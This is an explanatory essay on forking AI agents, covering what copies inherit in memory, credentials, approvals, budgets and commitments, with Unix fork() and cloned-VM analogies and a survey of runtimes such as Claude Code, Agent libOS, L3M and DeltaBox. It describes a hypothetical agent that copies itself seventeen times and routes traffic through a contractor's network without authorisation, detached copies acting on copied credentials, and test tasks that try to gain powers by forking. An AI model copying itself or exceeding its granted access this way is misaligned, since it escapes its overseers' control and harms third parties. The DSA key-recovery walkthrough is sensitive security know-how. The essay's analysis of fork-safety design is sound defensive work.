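# What forked AI agents inherit: promises, memories, credentials and responsibility

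## What forking an AI agent involves, and why inheritance is a question

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act. The model reads its instructions and the results so far, then proposes a step, such as searching a catalogue or paying an invoice. The surrounding software, called the runtime, carries out the step by calling an outside program or service (a tool), returns the result to the model, and stores the agent's state between steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy goods. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

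Since an agent's state consists largely of data, an operator can copy it in the middle of a job. A fork is an operation after which two or more agents continue from the recorded state of one. The agent as it was before the fork is the source agent. Every agent that runs afterwards is a copy, even one that keeps the source agent's identifier, because calling that one "the original" would prejudge who inherits what. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that such operations let an agent explore alternatives, recover from errors and reuse earlier work without restarting the task. But the source agent may also have had a budget, a debt to a supplier, permission to do something once, or a mistake to answer for, and copying the data does not double any of these.

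### The parts of a deployed agent

An agent that runs for more than one task accumulates more than memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state from one task to the next, and sorts that state into three layers. Object state is what the agent carries forward, such as remembered facts and unfinished tasks. A "governance envelope" holds the permissions, credentials and records of origin that determine whether a stored item may influence an action. External commitments are the payments the agent has already made, the messages it has sent and the files it has changed.

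Forking an agent does not usually copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a language model responds. Both copies send their requests to the same model, which thousands of unrelated agents may also use. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) leaves the model out of its definition of a persistent agent. Under that definition, the agent consists of an identity record, a durable memory and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies, while the model, the host machine and the chat accounts are replaceable attachments. In one trial, Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from the Codex runtime to Claude Code, which also changed the model. The agent's identity record, memory and 22 past task numbers survived intact. The trial covered only records, and Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaved the same way under both models.

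A fork copies the context, which is the text the model reads at each step (instructions, conversation and results of tool calls). Both copies therefore start with the same account of the work so far. Stored memory consists of files or database entries that outlast the context. The operator can give each copy its own duplicate, in which case the two sets of records will diverge, or let both copies read and write one store, in which case an entry from one may influence the other. The list of open tasks, with its deadlines and scheduled actions, can be duplicated as easily as any other file, but some runtimes deliberately omit part of it. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the fork operation discards pending actions.

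Credentials and permission settings cause more trouble when an agent is forked. A credential is data, such as a token or key, that proves to a service what its holder may do. A copied token gives the fork the same access as the original, because a service that checks only the token cannot distinguish between the two agents. Zhao and Zhao allow a runtime to keep secrets out of an agent's saved state and store only a reference to them when the agent moves between machines. Permission settings are the runtime's rules for what the agent may do without asking a person. Whether a copy receives them can depend on the command that created it. *Manage sessions*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, lists one way of forking that keeps the approvals a user gave for the session and another that drops them.

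Everything else lies outside the agent. Forking does not copy the bank balance, the supplier's order book or the emails in other people's inboxes. If the agent's memory contains a figure for the balance, a fork copies the figure but not the money. The agent often cannot undo its effects on these things because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any way to roll back state.

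### Forked sessions, subagents and restored checkpoints

In the simplest kind of fork, the operator copies a saved conversation with the agent, called a session, and continues both versions. Forks differ in how much of the agent's running state they preserve. Some agent software runs inside a container, an isolated package of programs and files, and can fork only by stopping, saving and relaunching it. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that this discards whatever the programs held in working memory. The method in *BunshinRL* (2026) copies working memory too. It briefly freezes the source, records its processes, open files and memory, rebuilds them in a separate container, and lets both run independently. The two share any memory that has not changed, so it does not have to be copied in advance. Programs inside the copy see their old process numbers, although the host machine assigns new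 ones.

An agent can also start a subagent, a second agent that does part of its task. An ordinary subagent receives a description of the job and little of what came before. If the runtime passes on the full history, though, the subagent continues from its parent's recorded state, and the operation is a fork. Both agents then hold the same history. The parent's role of waiting for a result may suggest that it should keep the promises and the budget, but that role comes from how the operator arranged the work.

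An operator who knows what a copy of an agent remembers still has to check what it may do, because a copy does not necessarily inherit both history and powers. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent lacks the parent's conversation but runs under the same credentials. *L3M* (2026) presents a runtime in which a fork inherits the whole transcript up to a chosen point and receives powers no wider than the source's.

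Restoring a checkpoint, which means restarting an agent from a saved state, is a kind of fork because two runs continue from the same state, one after the other. It is easy to overlook because only one agent may be running at a time. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval for one purchase, picks a supplier and authorises payment. Then it returns to the checkpoint to look at a different supplier. The effects of the first run remain, but the restored state predates both the approval and the payment. If the runtime relies on that state alone, the agent may request the same approval again, or carry on with the new supplier although it has already authorised payment to the old one.

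Runtimes differ in what they rewind. In *L3M*, going back to an earlier turn restores files that the agent changed but doesn't undo web requests it has already sent. The rollback in *Planarian* (2026) covers files, running processes and the affected state of remote services, but keeps the agent's context so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. A restored agent may therefore have no record of things that happened, or may remember things that the runtime has since reversed.

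Writers also use "fork" differently. Zhao and Zhao reserve it for creating an independently governed agent with a new identity and its own private state. When the same checkpoint runs twice at once, they call it replication. In both cases, two agents continue from one past, and someone must divide up what the source agent had. Replication adds a hazard, which they illustrate with an agent's directory copied to two servers. Both copies carry the same identifier, so it does not settle which of them may act, and they cannot both safely behave as the sole continuation.

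### Why both copies cannot be the source agent

Philosophers discuss a similar case called fission, in which one person has two successors with equally good claims to be that person. In the standard version, surgeons transplant the two halves of a brain into two bodies, and both patients wake with the original person's memories and character. If the original person were, in the strict sense, the same person as each patient, then the patients would be the same person as each other, but there are two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reaches the same contradiction by counting people, since the story would contain exactly one person and also more than one. The same reasoning applies to software. If the source agent were both copy A and copy B, then A would be B. But A can stop while B keeps running, so they are two agents, and the source agent cannot be both.

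*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) notes the parallel between agent forking and the fission cases of the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) accepted that identity is one-to-one and argued that people can separate the important questions about survival, memory and responsibility from the question of identity. He also remarked that no one thinks "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer. An operator needs answers about money and permissions but can perhaps do without one about identity.

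The operator needs those answers at once. Copies may take their next steps within seconds of the fork, and if nobody has decided which copy holds which power, that will depend on what the runtime happened to copy. If it copied the token, both copies can spend. The operator also can't derive the answers from the identity argument alone. If neither copy is the source agent, and the source's obligations ended with it, a company could shed a debt by forking the agent that took it on. If each copy instead inherited everything in full, every fork would double the budget. A lawyer might argue that the debt was always the company's and so survives any fork. That may well be right, but the operator would still have to decide which copy should send the money.

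Zhao and Zhao's rule is that copying memory does not copy authority. Two copies can hold the same memories and give the same answers about who they are, but only the authorised successor may resume as the sole continuation. Their protocol enforces this rule among copies that respect its records, but it cannot stop a detached copy that has its own working credentials. In that case, they write, someone must revoke the credentials, or the outside service or a separate authority must block the copy.

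Which copy inherits what also matters to outsiders. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection, with help from several other AI systems. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. One of the agents approved the routing, but none of the surviving systems accounts for the decision. The investigators could count the original and its copies as one agent or as eighteen. Identifying the hardware would not settle the count, since even a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips. A record made at the time of the fork would at least show the investigators which copy had which job and which powers.

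### A purchasing agent forked at noon

Consider a wholesaler that runs a single purchasing agent. The wholesaler is the agent's principal. At noon it forks the agent into copies A and B so that two agents can share the afternoon's work. Both continue from the same recorded state, which contains these items:

| Item | On record at noon | What the fork leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $5,000, with $1,200 spent | Whether A and B share the remainder or each may spend it |
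| Promise to a supplier | $800 by Friday | Which copy must pay |
| Single-use approval | One refund of $600 | Which copy may use it |
| Stock record | 100 units | How to keep the count right once both copies change it |
| Overcharge | $300 too much, taken from a customer yesterday | Who answers for it and puts it right |

The source agent had $3,800 left to spend, and each copy's records show the same amount. If nothing outside the copies tracks their combined spending, they can spend another $7,600 between them, which would bring the total to $8,800 against a limit of $5,000.

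The promise is a commitment, an obligation that one party owes another, and it appears among the open tasks of both copies. Both may pay, so that the supplier receives $1,600, or each may leave the payment to the other, so that nothing is sent by Friday. The refund approval is good for one use, but if the copies hold separate duplicates, B's still appears unused after A uses its own, and the wholesaler could refund $1,200. Both memories also record 100 units of stock, but the warehouse holds only 100 in total, so each copy could offer all of them to a different buyer.

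The overcharge happened while only one agent was running, so no decision at noon can prevent it. The $600 refund is for a different matter, and the customer is still $300 out of pocket. Both copies have the transaction in their history as something the agent did.

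## How Unix copies a running program, and the bugs that follow

Programmers had to decide what a copy inherits long before anyone forked an AI agent. Unix, which Bell Labs developed from around 1970 and which Linux and macOS follow in design, starts new programs by copying ones that are already running. A running program, together with its memory and open files, is called a process. The kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware, copies a process when the process calls fork(). The designers needed a rule for what happens to each kind of state when one process becomes two. POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, sets out those rules, and programmers have learned over fifty years of use which ones cause trouble.

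### From one process to two

Suppose process number 500 calls fork(). The kernel checks that the user has not reached the limit on processes and that there is enough memory for another. If either check fails, fork() returns −1 and the kernel makes no copy. Otherwise the kernel creates a second process, called the child, gives it an unused number such as 501, and records 500 as its parent.

The child also needs the parent's memory, which may run to gigabytes. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, Linux copies only the page tables, which record where each block (or page) of a process's data is in physical memory. Parent and child then read the same pages. When either writes to a page, the kernel first copies that page, so the other process doesn't see the change. This technique, called copy-on-write, makes forking fast, and each process behaves as if it had its own memory from the start.

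Both processes continue from the point where fork() returns, but it returns 501, the child's number, in the parent and 0 in the child. Their memories are otherwise identical at that moment, so the program has to check this value to give them different work. A web server may have the parent wait for the next visitor while the child answers the current one. Often the child calls exec instead, which replaces the copied program with a different one but keeps the process number. A command shell starts programs this way, and the child can close files or reduce its own permissions between fork() and exec.

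The Open Group's *fork*, the POSIX text, defines the child as an exact copy of the parent apart from a list of exceptions. The result is four kinds of treatment:

| Treatment | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Memory, user identity | Each process has its own, and later changes stay private |
| Shared | Open files and the position reached in each | What one process does affects the other |
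| Reset | Pending signals, timers, processor time used | The child starts with none, or at zero |
| Lost | All threads except the one that called fork() | The parent keeps them and the child lacks them |

The child inherits its parent's user identity, which determines what files a process may open, so it has the same access as its parent. A process refers to an open file by a number, the file descriptor, which points to a kernel entry that records the current position in the file. Forking copies the descriptor but not the entry, so the two processes share a position in the file. If the parent has read 100 bytes and the child reads the next 50, the parent's next read starts at byte 151.

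Signals are short notices to a process, such as the order to stop sent when someone presses Ctrl-C. The child starts with none pending, because a signal sent before the fork was meant for the parent alone. A signal sent to the whole group after the fork must reach both. The Open Group notes that many older systems broke this rule by delivering a signal that arrived during the fork to the parent but not the child.

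A thread is a sequence of steps that runs alongside others within one process and shares their memory. The standard rejects an alternative called forkall(), which would copy every thread. If one thread were reading from a file during the fork, two would be reading from it afterwards, and the program would have to keep them from interfering with each other. Copying only the thread that called fork avoids this duplication but causes a different bug.

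### Four bugs and their repairs

Writing to a disk is slow, so programs collect their output in an area of memory called a buffer and send it in batches. Suppose a program forks after putting the payment order "pay supplier $800" in its buffer but before sending it to a file. The kernel copies the buffer with the rest of the program's memory, each process later empties its own buffer, and the file contains the order twice. The kernel can't prevent this because it can't tell a software library's buffer from any other memory. The programmer must know that the buffer exists and either empty it before forking or end the child with _exit(), which stops a process without sending what its buffers hold.

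The second bug comes from the missing threads. When threads share data, a lock ensures that only one changes it at a time. *A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) describes a common case, in which one thread forks while another is reserving memory and holds the lock on the program's memory records. The child's copy of the lock is still marked as taken, but the thread that would release it doesn't exist in the child. As soon as the child tries to reserve memory, it waits forever. Forcing the lock open may not help, since the missing thread may have left the data half changed.

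A program can use pthread_atfork() to register functions that run just before and after each fork, so that it can take all its locks beforehand and release them in both parent and child. This works only if every library in the program does the same. In *Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well*, a discussion among Python's developers, one participant points out that ordinary users cannot add such functions to other people's libraries, and that many library authors don't use them. Under POSIX's stricter rule, after a program with several threads forks, the child may safely call only a short list of functions until it calls exec, and malloc(), the standard function for allocating memory, is not on the list.

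The third bug is repeated random numbers. A typical generator computes each number from a stored state and then updates the state. The parent and child start with the same state, so they will produce the same numbers, which is dangerous if they use them as encryption keys or as labels that must be unique. To prevent this, the child needs to reseed, or mix fresh unpredictable data into its state. Linux lets a program mark an area of memory so that the child finds it filled with zeros, and a generator can check for the zeros and reseed when it finds them. This protects only generators written to use the feature.

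In the fourth bug, the child inherits an open file it should not have. Say a server has opened its customer database and then starts an outside program to resize a picture. Even if the resizing program has no permission to open the database by name, it can read the database through the inherited descriptor. The programmer can prevent this by marking the descriptor close-on-exec, which makes the kernel close it when the child switches to the new program. That mark has no effect in a child that never calls exec, so the 2024 edition of POSIX adds a close-on-fork mark. The child still inherits the file by default, unless the programmer remembers to set one of these marks. Baumann and colleagues object to this default because it violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires.

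A program that wants to start a different program can avoid most of these problems with posix_spawn(), which creates a process from a named program file and a list of adjustments. The new process does not get the old one's memory, so it has no stale buffers, locks or generator states. It still inherits open files that are not marked to be closed. Baumann and colleagues also note that posix_spawn() cannot yet make some of the less common adjustments, and that the caller cannot tell a failure during set-up from the new program ending. posix_spawn() also cannot create a child that carries on from where the parent was.

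### Cloned virtual machines

The random-number bug reappears on a larger scale when an operator copies a whole computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. The operator can save a snapshot of its entire state, including working memory, and start it from there as often as needed. Security experts recommended browsing inside a virtual machine because the user could remove any malicious software by returning to a clean snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, tested whether reusing snapshots endangers encrypted web traffic.

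They opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and visited a secure server. Then they returned to the snapshot and visited a second one. At the start of a secure connection, the browser picks a random secret from which both sides derive the encryption keys. The test servers recorded these secrets. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, so someone who ran one site could have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. The fault disappeared if the user caused 100 mouse events after returning to the snapshot, because Firefox then mixed in new data. Chrome on Linux repeated the secret only if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. The other browsers on Windows never gave two servers the same secret, though they sometimes repeated one to the same server.

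The consequences were worse for servers. Ristenpart and Yilek showed that an attacker could obtain the secret signing key of an Apache web server that used the DSA signature method. To sign a message with numerical digest h, the server picks a random number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes s = (h + xr)/k, where x is the secret key and all arithmetic is modulo a public prime. If two runs from one snapshot use the same k for different messages, they also share r, and subtracting the signatures gives s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/k. The attacker knows everything in this equation except k, so they can solve for it, compute x = (s₁k − h₁)/r, and use the key to impersonate the server.

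Apache took precautions against the ordinary fork. Its main process prepares a random-number generator and then forks, so every child starts with the same state, but each adds the time, its process number and some of its working memory before it handles a request. Process numbers differ between a parent and its children, but they are the same in two runs of one snapshot. A restored machine also has nothing like fork()'s return value to show that it is a copy. Asking the operating system for new random data may not help either. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's own generator produced the same bits each time the machine resumed from a snapshot.

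Hypervisor makers responded with a generation identifier, a value kept outside the snapshot. It changes each time the machine restarts from a snapshot, according to the proposal in *drivers/virt* (2020). The operating system compares the identifier with the last value it read and reseeds its random-number generator if they differ. Donenfeld (2022) added this to Linux in *virt*. In 2024, two standard random-number functions in NetBSD, another Unix-like system, still did not reseed after such a copy (NetBSD, 2024).

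Even with the identifier, there is a short interval between the restart and the reseeding. Only the kernel's generator is reseeded, and many programs keep their own. Donenfeld's first patches deliberately did not notify ordinary programs, but he later proposed a separate value that programs could monitor for changes. Ristenpart and Yilek had suggested a different defence, which does not require the machine to detect that it is a copy. The software combines the random number with the message and the key before using it, so two clones that sign different messages use different values of k even if their generators produce the same number.

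### Should operating systems keep fork()?

Baumann and colleagues want operating systems to drop fork() as a basic operation. They see it as a shortcut that suited the small machines of the 1970s. The first Unix version took 27 lines of code, and programmers liked it because it needed no instructions, since the child got everything. POSIX has since accumulated 25 special cases, and the designer of any new operating-system feature has to work out how a fork should affect it. The operating system cannot copy some state at all, such as what is on a graphics processor, so a process that uses one cannot safely fork.

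They also describe their experience with K42, a research operating system that allowed any process to fork at any time. Every component needed its own rule for forking, even if its processes had no reason to fork. They concluded that they should have restricted forking to single-threaded processes.

Their speed measurements support the same conclusion. On one test machine, posix_spawn() took about half a millisecond regardless of the parent's size, while the time for fork() and exec grew with the parent's memory. Copy-on-write can also lead to memory shortages. After a large process forks, the parent and child could in principle each rewrite all their pages, which would take twice the memory. By default, Linux allows the fork without reserving that much, and kills processes if memory later runs out.

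Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued over the paper in the comments on LWN's *Microsoft Research* (2019). One defender attributed part of Git's slowness on Windows to the lack of fork(). Another accepted a spawn operation for simple cases as long as fork() remained for hard ones, and blamed the memory trouble on oversized programs that developers should have split up. A critic replied that a Java server may hold tens of gigabytes for good reasons, and that designing every program around the weaknesses of fork() proves the paper's point. A later commenter wrote that copying everything and cleaning up afterwards is easy for the programmer but constrains the kernel, whereas spawning is easy for the kernel but makes the programmer specify many settings.

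The commenters offered no measurements, but the paper's measurements concern starting a *different* program, where the copied memory is wasted. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some software forks because it needs the parent's state. Android starts apps from a process that has already loaded the common libraries, and the Redis database forks to save a consistent snapshot while it keeps running. For these uses they propose a separate snapshot operation, though they acknowledge that existing designs do not cover every case.

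### Why Python changed its default

The Python programming language has since moved away from plain forking. Its multiprocessing module, which runs parts of a program in parallel, offers three ways to start a process. "Fork" copies the running program, and "spawn" starts a new Python interpreter. "Forkserver" starts a small helper process when the program first selects the method, then forks later processes from the helper instead of the main program.

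Python's multiprocessing module used fork by default on Linux until version 3.14, which switched to forkserver. According to Python's official *multiprocessing* documentation, the aim was to keep the speed of forking while avoiding the common problems with threads. On macOS, Python had already switched to spawn in version 3.8, because Apple's system libraries may start threads. Fork is no longer the default on any platform, but programs can still use it.

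*Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well* shows why the developers thought the old default indefensible. Many scientific libraries start threads without telling the user, so a program could freeze at random because of code its author had never seen. One participant posted a short example that froze fairly reliably, in which a thread prints "hello" while the main program starts a child that does nothing. The original proposal was to use spawn everywhere, but others preferred forkserver because its helper process normally has only one thread and starts children faster than spawn does.

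The change can break programs that relied on automatic inheritance. *Prefer multiprocessing 'fork' start method if available* (Logan, 2025) patches capturer, a Python package that depends on sharing open files with its child processes, so that it explicitly requests fork. Both spawn and forkserver also require a program to convert whatever it passes to the child into a stream of bytes, which is impossible for some Python objects. The participants accepted such breakage because an error message is easier to deal with than a program that freezes without explanation.

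### What carries over to AI agents

An agent runtime can use all four treatments if someone assigns each item of state to one of them. When the wholesaler's purchasing agent is forked at noon into A and B, each copy can have its own context and private notes, which are like ordinary memory. Before the fork, the runtime should send or remove any message waiting to go out, just as a program empties its buffers, so that A and B don't both send it.

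The stock record and the spending limit belong with the shared state, in one place that both copies consult. A and B can still both read "100 units" before either records a sale, so the runtime also needs a lock or some other way to check and change the figure in a single step.

Identifiers, random values and scheduled reminders should start afresh in at least one copy, but resetting the wrong item can be worse than copying it. Unix sets the child's count of processor time to zero. If the runtime did the same with B's record of the $1,200 already spent, B would have a full $5,000 available. A would still have $3,800, so total spending, including the original $1,200, could reach $10,000.

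A request still in progress at noon should stay with one copy, like the threads that remain with the parent. The other copy's context then needs correcting. Suppose the source agent had asked a supplier for a quote and the runtime delivers the reply only to A. B's context still shows the quote as pending, so B may keep waiting for it, like a child process waiting for a lock that no thread will release. The runtime must also tell each copy which one it is, because their contexts are identical until something is added to one of them.

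The history of fork() also suggests that, at least for access to files and services, it is better to list what a copy receives than what it must not have. An ordinary subagent resembles a spawned process and avoids most of these bugs, but it cannot replace a fork when the copy needs the agent's history. In that case, an operator could use the idea behind forkserver and fork from a checkpoint saved before the agent obtained any approvals.

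Unix has no rule for the $800 that the source agent promised the supplier, because processes don't make promises. The kernel would copy a note of the debt like anything else in memory. The operator could leave the debt with whichever copy keeps the old identifier, much as a parent process keeps its number and its locks. But a parent process can end while its child keeps running, and the child does not take over the parent's unfinished work. If A kept the debt under that rule and stopped on Thursday, the supplier would still be owed $800 on Friday, and B would have no instruction to pay it.

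## What current agent software copies, resets and drops at a fork

Nearly all agent runtimes copy the conversation at a fork, but they handle permissions differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can fork in three ways: by typing /branch during a session, by reopening a saved session with the option --fork-session, or by starting a forked subagent, which receives the full conversation. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard that lets code editors and similar programs work with different agents, and its developers have proposed a session/fork operation. Two research papers, *Agent libOS* and *L3M*, describe runtimes that fork an agent from its saved records. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox, an isolated environment for an agent's work, that copies the running program itself.

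In the table, "not stated" means that the developers give no rule for that item when an agent forks.

| System | History | Stored memory | Tools | Permissions | Pending actions | Budget | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, /branch | Copied | Kept per project | Not stated | Session approvals kept | Background work continues and reports to the branch | Not stated | New session ID |
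| Claude Code, --fork-session | Copied | Kept per project | Servers set by a launch option must be given again | Session approvals dropped | Interrupted tool calls not rerun | Usage counts for an active goal restart | New session ID |
| Claude Code, forked subagent | Copied | Whatever the parent had loaded | Parent's exact set | Parent's mode; session-wide approvals apply to both | Not stated | Parent's usage limits | Own agent ID |
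| Agent Client Protocol | Copied, whole or up to a chosen point | Not stated | Servers named in the request | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | New session ID |
| *Agent libOS* | From the checkpoint | From the checkpoint | From the checkpoint | Rechecked and narrowed | Discarded | Reserved against the parent | New process IDs |
| *L3M* | Copied up to a chosen point | Copied | Those its grant covers | No wider than the source's | Not stated | Stated only for spawned children | New agent |
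| DeltaBox | In the copied process | Private view of task files; others shared | Not stated | Not stated | Forks only between actions | Not stated | New process; no agent ID stated |

Anthropic does not date its documentation, but its page on sessions, which covers /branch and --fork-session, mentions versions of Claude Code up to 2.1.285, and its page on subagents mentions versions up to 2.1.314. The /fork command normally copies the session into a new background session. If the user has turned off the screen that lists background agents, it starts a forked subagent instead.

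### History, memory and files

Copying a conversation does not copy the files it refers to. Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude Code, warns that a forked agent edits the real files, and that any session in the same directory can see the changes. If the wholesaler's agent kept its stock record in a file, A and B would both edit that file. A forked subagent can avoid this if Claude starts it with its own Git worktree, a second working copy of the project's files.

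DeltaBox separates the children's files by default. It freezes the task's files at the moment of the fork and gives each child a private layer on top for its changes, which aren't visible to its siblings. The children still share the operating-system kernel, the network connection and everything on the disk outside the task's files.

Claude Code stores long-term notes by project, so two forked sessions in one project would presumably read and write the same notes. In *L3M*, each agent has its own Git branch with its instructions, lasting memories and any small programs it has written for itself. A fork inherits its source's branch and can then change it independently.

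Some systems can fork from an earlier point in the conversation. Under the Agent Client Protocol proposal, the agent lists the positions at which it can fork, and the client program picks one. If the client asks for a position that the agent doesn't support, the agent must return an error rather than copy the whole session. This would matter to an operator who wanted a copy from 11 o'clock, before the agent had learned of the refund approval, because a copy of the whole session would remember the approval.

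### Whether a copy gets the same tools

A forked subagent in Claude Code receives exactly the tools its parent has. Other subagents receive a filtered set that leaves out, for example, the tool for asking the user a question. Anthropic gives cost as the reason for the difference. Model providers cache text they have recently processed and charge less for a request that begins with the same text. A fork has the same instructions and tool definitions as its parent, so its first request can use the parent's cache.

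The identical tool list can include a tool that the fork cannot use. Claude Code limits how deeply subagents can be nested. At the limit, ordinary subagents lose the tool for starting more subagents, whereas a fork keeps the tool on its list but gets an error when it calls it. A runtime can therefore keep the cached text and still enforce a limit if it checks each call. *Agent libOS* makes it a general principle that the tools a model can see determine only what it may request, with separate checks on what it may do.

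*L3M* removes forbidden tools from the model's tool list. Each agent has a grant, which records its permissions. When the agent starts, the runtime issues it a token for each permission and offers the model only the tools those tokens cover. A fork with a narrower grant than its source would get a shorter list. It would probably lose some of the cache saving, but the model would not waste steps on calls that would fail.

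In the Agent Client Protocol, a forked session gets its tools from the fork request. The client specifies a working directory and the tool servers, which are the outside programs that supply the agent's tools. The developers first planned to accept only the identifier of the session to copy. They changed this because Claude doesn't keep the list of tool servers for an inactive session, so it couldn't have forked one from the identifier alone. The change also lets a user add tools by forking, but the proposal advises against changing the tools because the agent built the copied conversation with the old ones. A copy of the purchasing agent might read in its history that it pays suppliers through a service it can no longer access. An agent may refuse a fork request if it can't fork with the requested options.

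### Whether approvals survive

In Claude Code, a user can approve an action once or for the rest of the session. Session approvals survive /branch but not --fork-session, though both copy the same conversation. Anthropic attributes the difference to where the approvals are kept, which is in the running program's memory. /branch has that same program write to a new transcript, while --fork-session starts a separate program that has no approvals. In explaining this, Anthropic doesn't say which copy ought to have them.

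Resetting a setting at a fork is sometimes less cautious than copying it, because the reset can remove a restriction and leave the fork with more freedom than its source. In plan mode, the agent studies the task and presents a plan for approval before it makes changes. If a session ended in plan mode, reopening it from the terminal normally restores that mode, but adding --fork-session starts the copy in whatever mode a new session would use. Depending on the user's settings, this can be auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and the user sees fewer permission requests.

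Forked subagents run in the background, and their permission requests appear in the user's main session. If the user approves a request for the whole session, the approval applies to the main conversation as well as the fork. For example, if B is a fork of A and asks to pay a supplier, approval for the session would let A make such payments too. An agent can't grant this approval itself, because Claude Code does not accept one agent's message as the user's consent to another's request.

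*Agent libOS* has the most detailed procedure. When it forks from a checkpoint, it rebuilds the copy's powers in six steps:

1. It gives the copied processes new identities.
2. It discards any actions that were pending when it saved the checkpoint.
3. It compares the saved permissions with the ones the source has now, and removes any that have expired or that someone has revoked.
4. It removes permissions that are good for only a limited number of uses.
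5. It writes a new limit on what the copy's task may involve, no wider than the old one.
6. It reserves the copy's budget against that of its parent process.

The third step deals with outdated checkpoints. Suppose the runtime saved the purchasing agent at 11:00, and at 11:30 the wholesaler withdrew the agent's permission to order from one supplier. A copy forked from that checkpoint at noon would remember having the permission but would not get it back. *Agent libOS* lets the current decision override the saved one, because restoring old state should not undo a revocation.

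Under the fourth step, the copy also loses the approval for the $600 refund. If the source agent is still running, only it can use the approval. If the source has stopped, someone at the wholesaler would have to issue the approval again. The runtime drops the approval despite this inconvenience to prevent a second refund.

*L3M* requires only that the fork's powers be no broader than the source's, and does not specify whether this excludes single-use approvals. That requirement alone would let both agents hold the same $600 approval, since neither copy would be broader than the original.

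### Unfinished work and budgets

When a user types /branch, commands and subagents already running in the background continue, but their results appear only in the branch. The original conversation's record therefore still shows the work as open, as in the example of the supplier's quote.

A session that restarts from its transcript, as with --fork-session, does not repeat an interrupted tool call, but it does restore scheduled tasks that have not expired. Anthropic lists no exception for forks, so a payment scheduled for Friday could end up in both the original session and the copy. *Agent libOS* avoids at least some of these duplicates by discarding pending actions, but someone then has to notice that they are missing from the copy.

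DeltaBox forks an agent only between actions, so that no action is half-finished when the agent is copied. The software that communicates with the language model is harder to pause because it keeps network connections open and runs several threads. Copying it could leave the copy waiting for a lock, as with Unix's fork(). Dong and colleagues therefore move this software into a separate program, a network proxy, which they do not copy. The proxy continues to receive the model's reply during the fork and stores it until the agent is ready. If other threads are still running in the agent, DeltaBox uses a slower method that saves all of them.

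The systems treat budgets even less consistently. In Claude Code, a goal that the user sets for a session carries over when the session restarts, but the turn count, the timer and the baseline for measuring token use all reset. Doing the same with a money budget would be the same error as resetting B's record of past spending. Forked subagents don't have this problem with usage limits, because their requests count towards the parent's limits.

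The budgets in *Agent libOS* measure things such as model calls, data read and processor time. Each charge counts against the agent that incurred it and against all of its ancestors, so creating more agents does not create more budget. *L3M* lends each spawned child a number of model calls out of its parent's allowance. If the parent may make *p* calls, lends *c₁* and *c₂* to two children and has *p′* left, then

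*c₁* + *c₂* + *p′* ≤ *p*.

With 100 calls, a parent could lend 40 to each of two children and keep 20. The runtime would then refuse a further loan of 30. The same rule would work for the wholesaler's remaining $3,800, but neither runtime's budget counts money. L3M describes the lending rule for spawned children but does not specify whether a fork's allowance works the same way.

### What the developers have tested

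Anthropic's pages describe how Claude Code behaves but report no tests of its fork rules. The session/fork operation is at an earlier stage. Its developers modelled it on Anthropic's Agent SDK and write that they still need to check it against other agents. According to the latest entry in its revision history (16 November 2026), the option to fork at a chosen position is in the protocol's schemas but still marked unstable.

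*Agent libOS* reports an experiment in which the runtime carried out 33 scripted tasks, some of which tried to gain powers by forking, loading a checkpoint or installing a new tool. With the full runtime, none of the 119 recorded effects went beyond what the task permitted. With the narrowing of permissions at forks switched off, 1 of 120 did, and one of the 33 tasks failed its safety check. This shows that the narrowing stopped a violation that the other checks missed. It is weak evidence of how often such a violation would happen in use, because the tasks followed prewritten plans and no language model chose the actions. The paper gives no separate results for discarding pending actions or reserving the budget.

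L3M's developers proved mathematically that a child's grant at the time of spawning never exceeds its parent's. They also proved the budget inequality for a single batch of loans, but not for a whole run in which children return calls and borrow again. The proofs cover the checks in the runtime's code and assume that the rest of the system, including the operating system, works as intended. The developers also ran L3M on 37 programming tasks to find out how much work an agent can do with restricted tools, but those results have no bearing on forks.

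Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox's copying by creating up to 64 children from a process that had used 64 MiB of memory. They measured the time until every child had read the inherited data and confirmed that it was correct. DeltaBox was 10 to 25 times faster than two existing sandboxes that copy whole virtual machines. Its file system also passed all 61 checks of how files behave after a checkpoint or a rollback. The team connected DeltaBox to several existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex. For Codex, it saves the agent's threads and any tools that are still running.

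None of these tests examined credentials. DeltaBox copies everything in the agent process's memory into every child, including any payment token. It also does not reverse what an agent has done to outside systems. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a write to a remote database requires support from the service, such as a transaction it can cancel.

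## Giving each copy an identifier and a record of its descent

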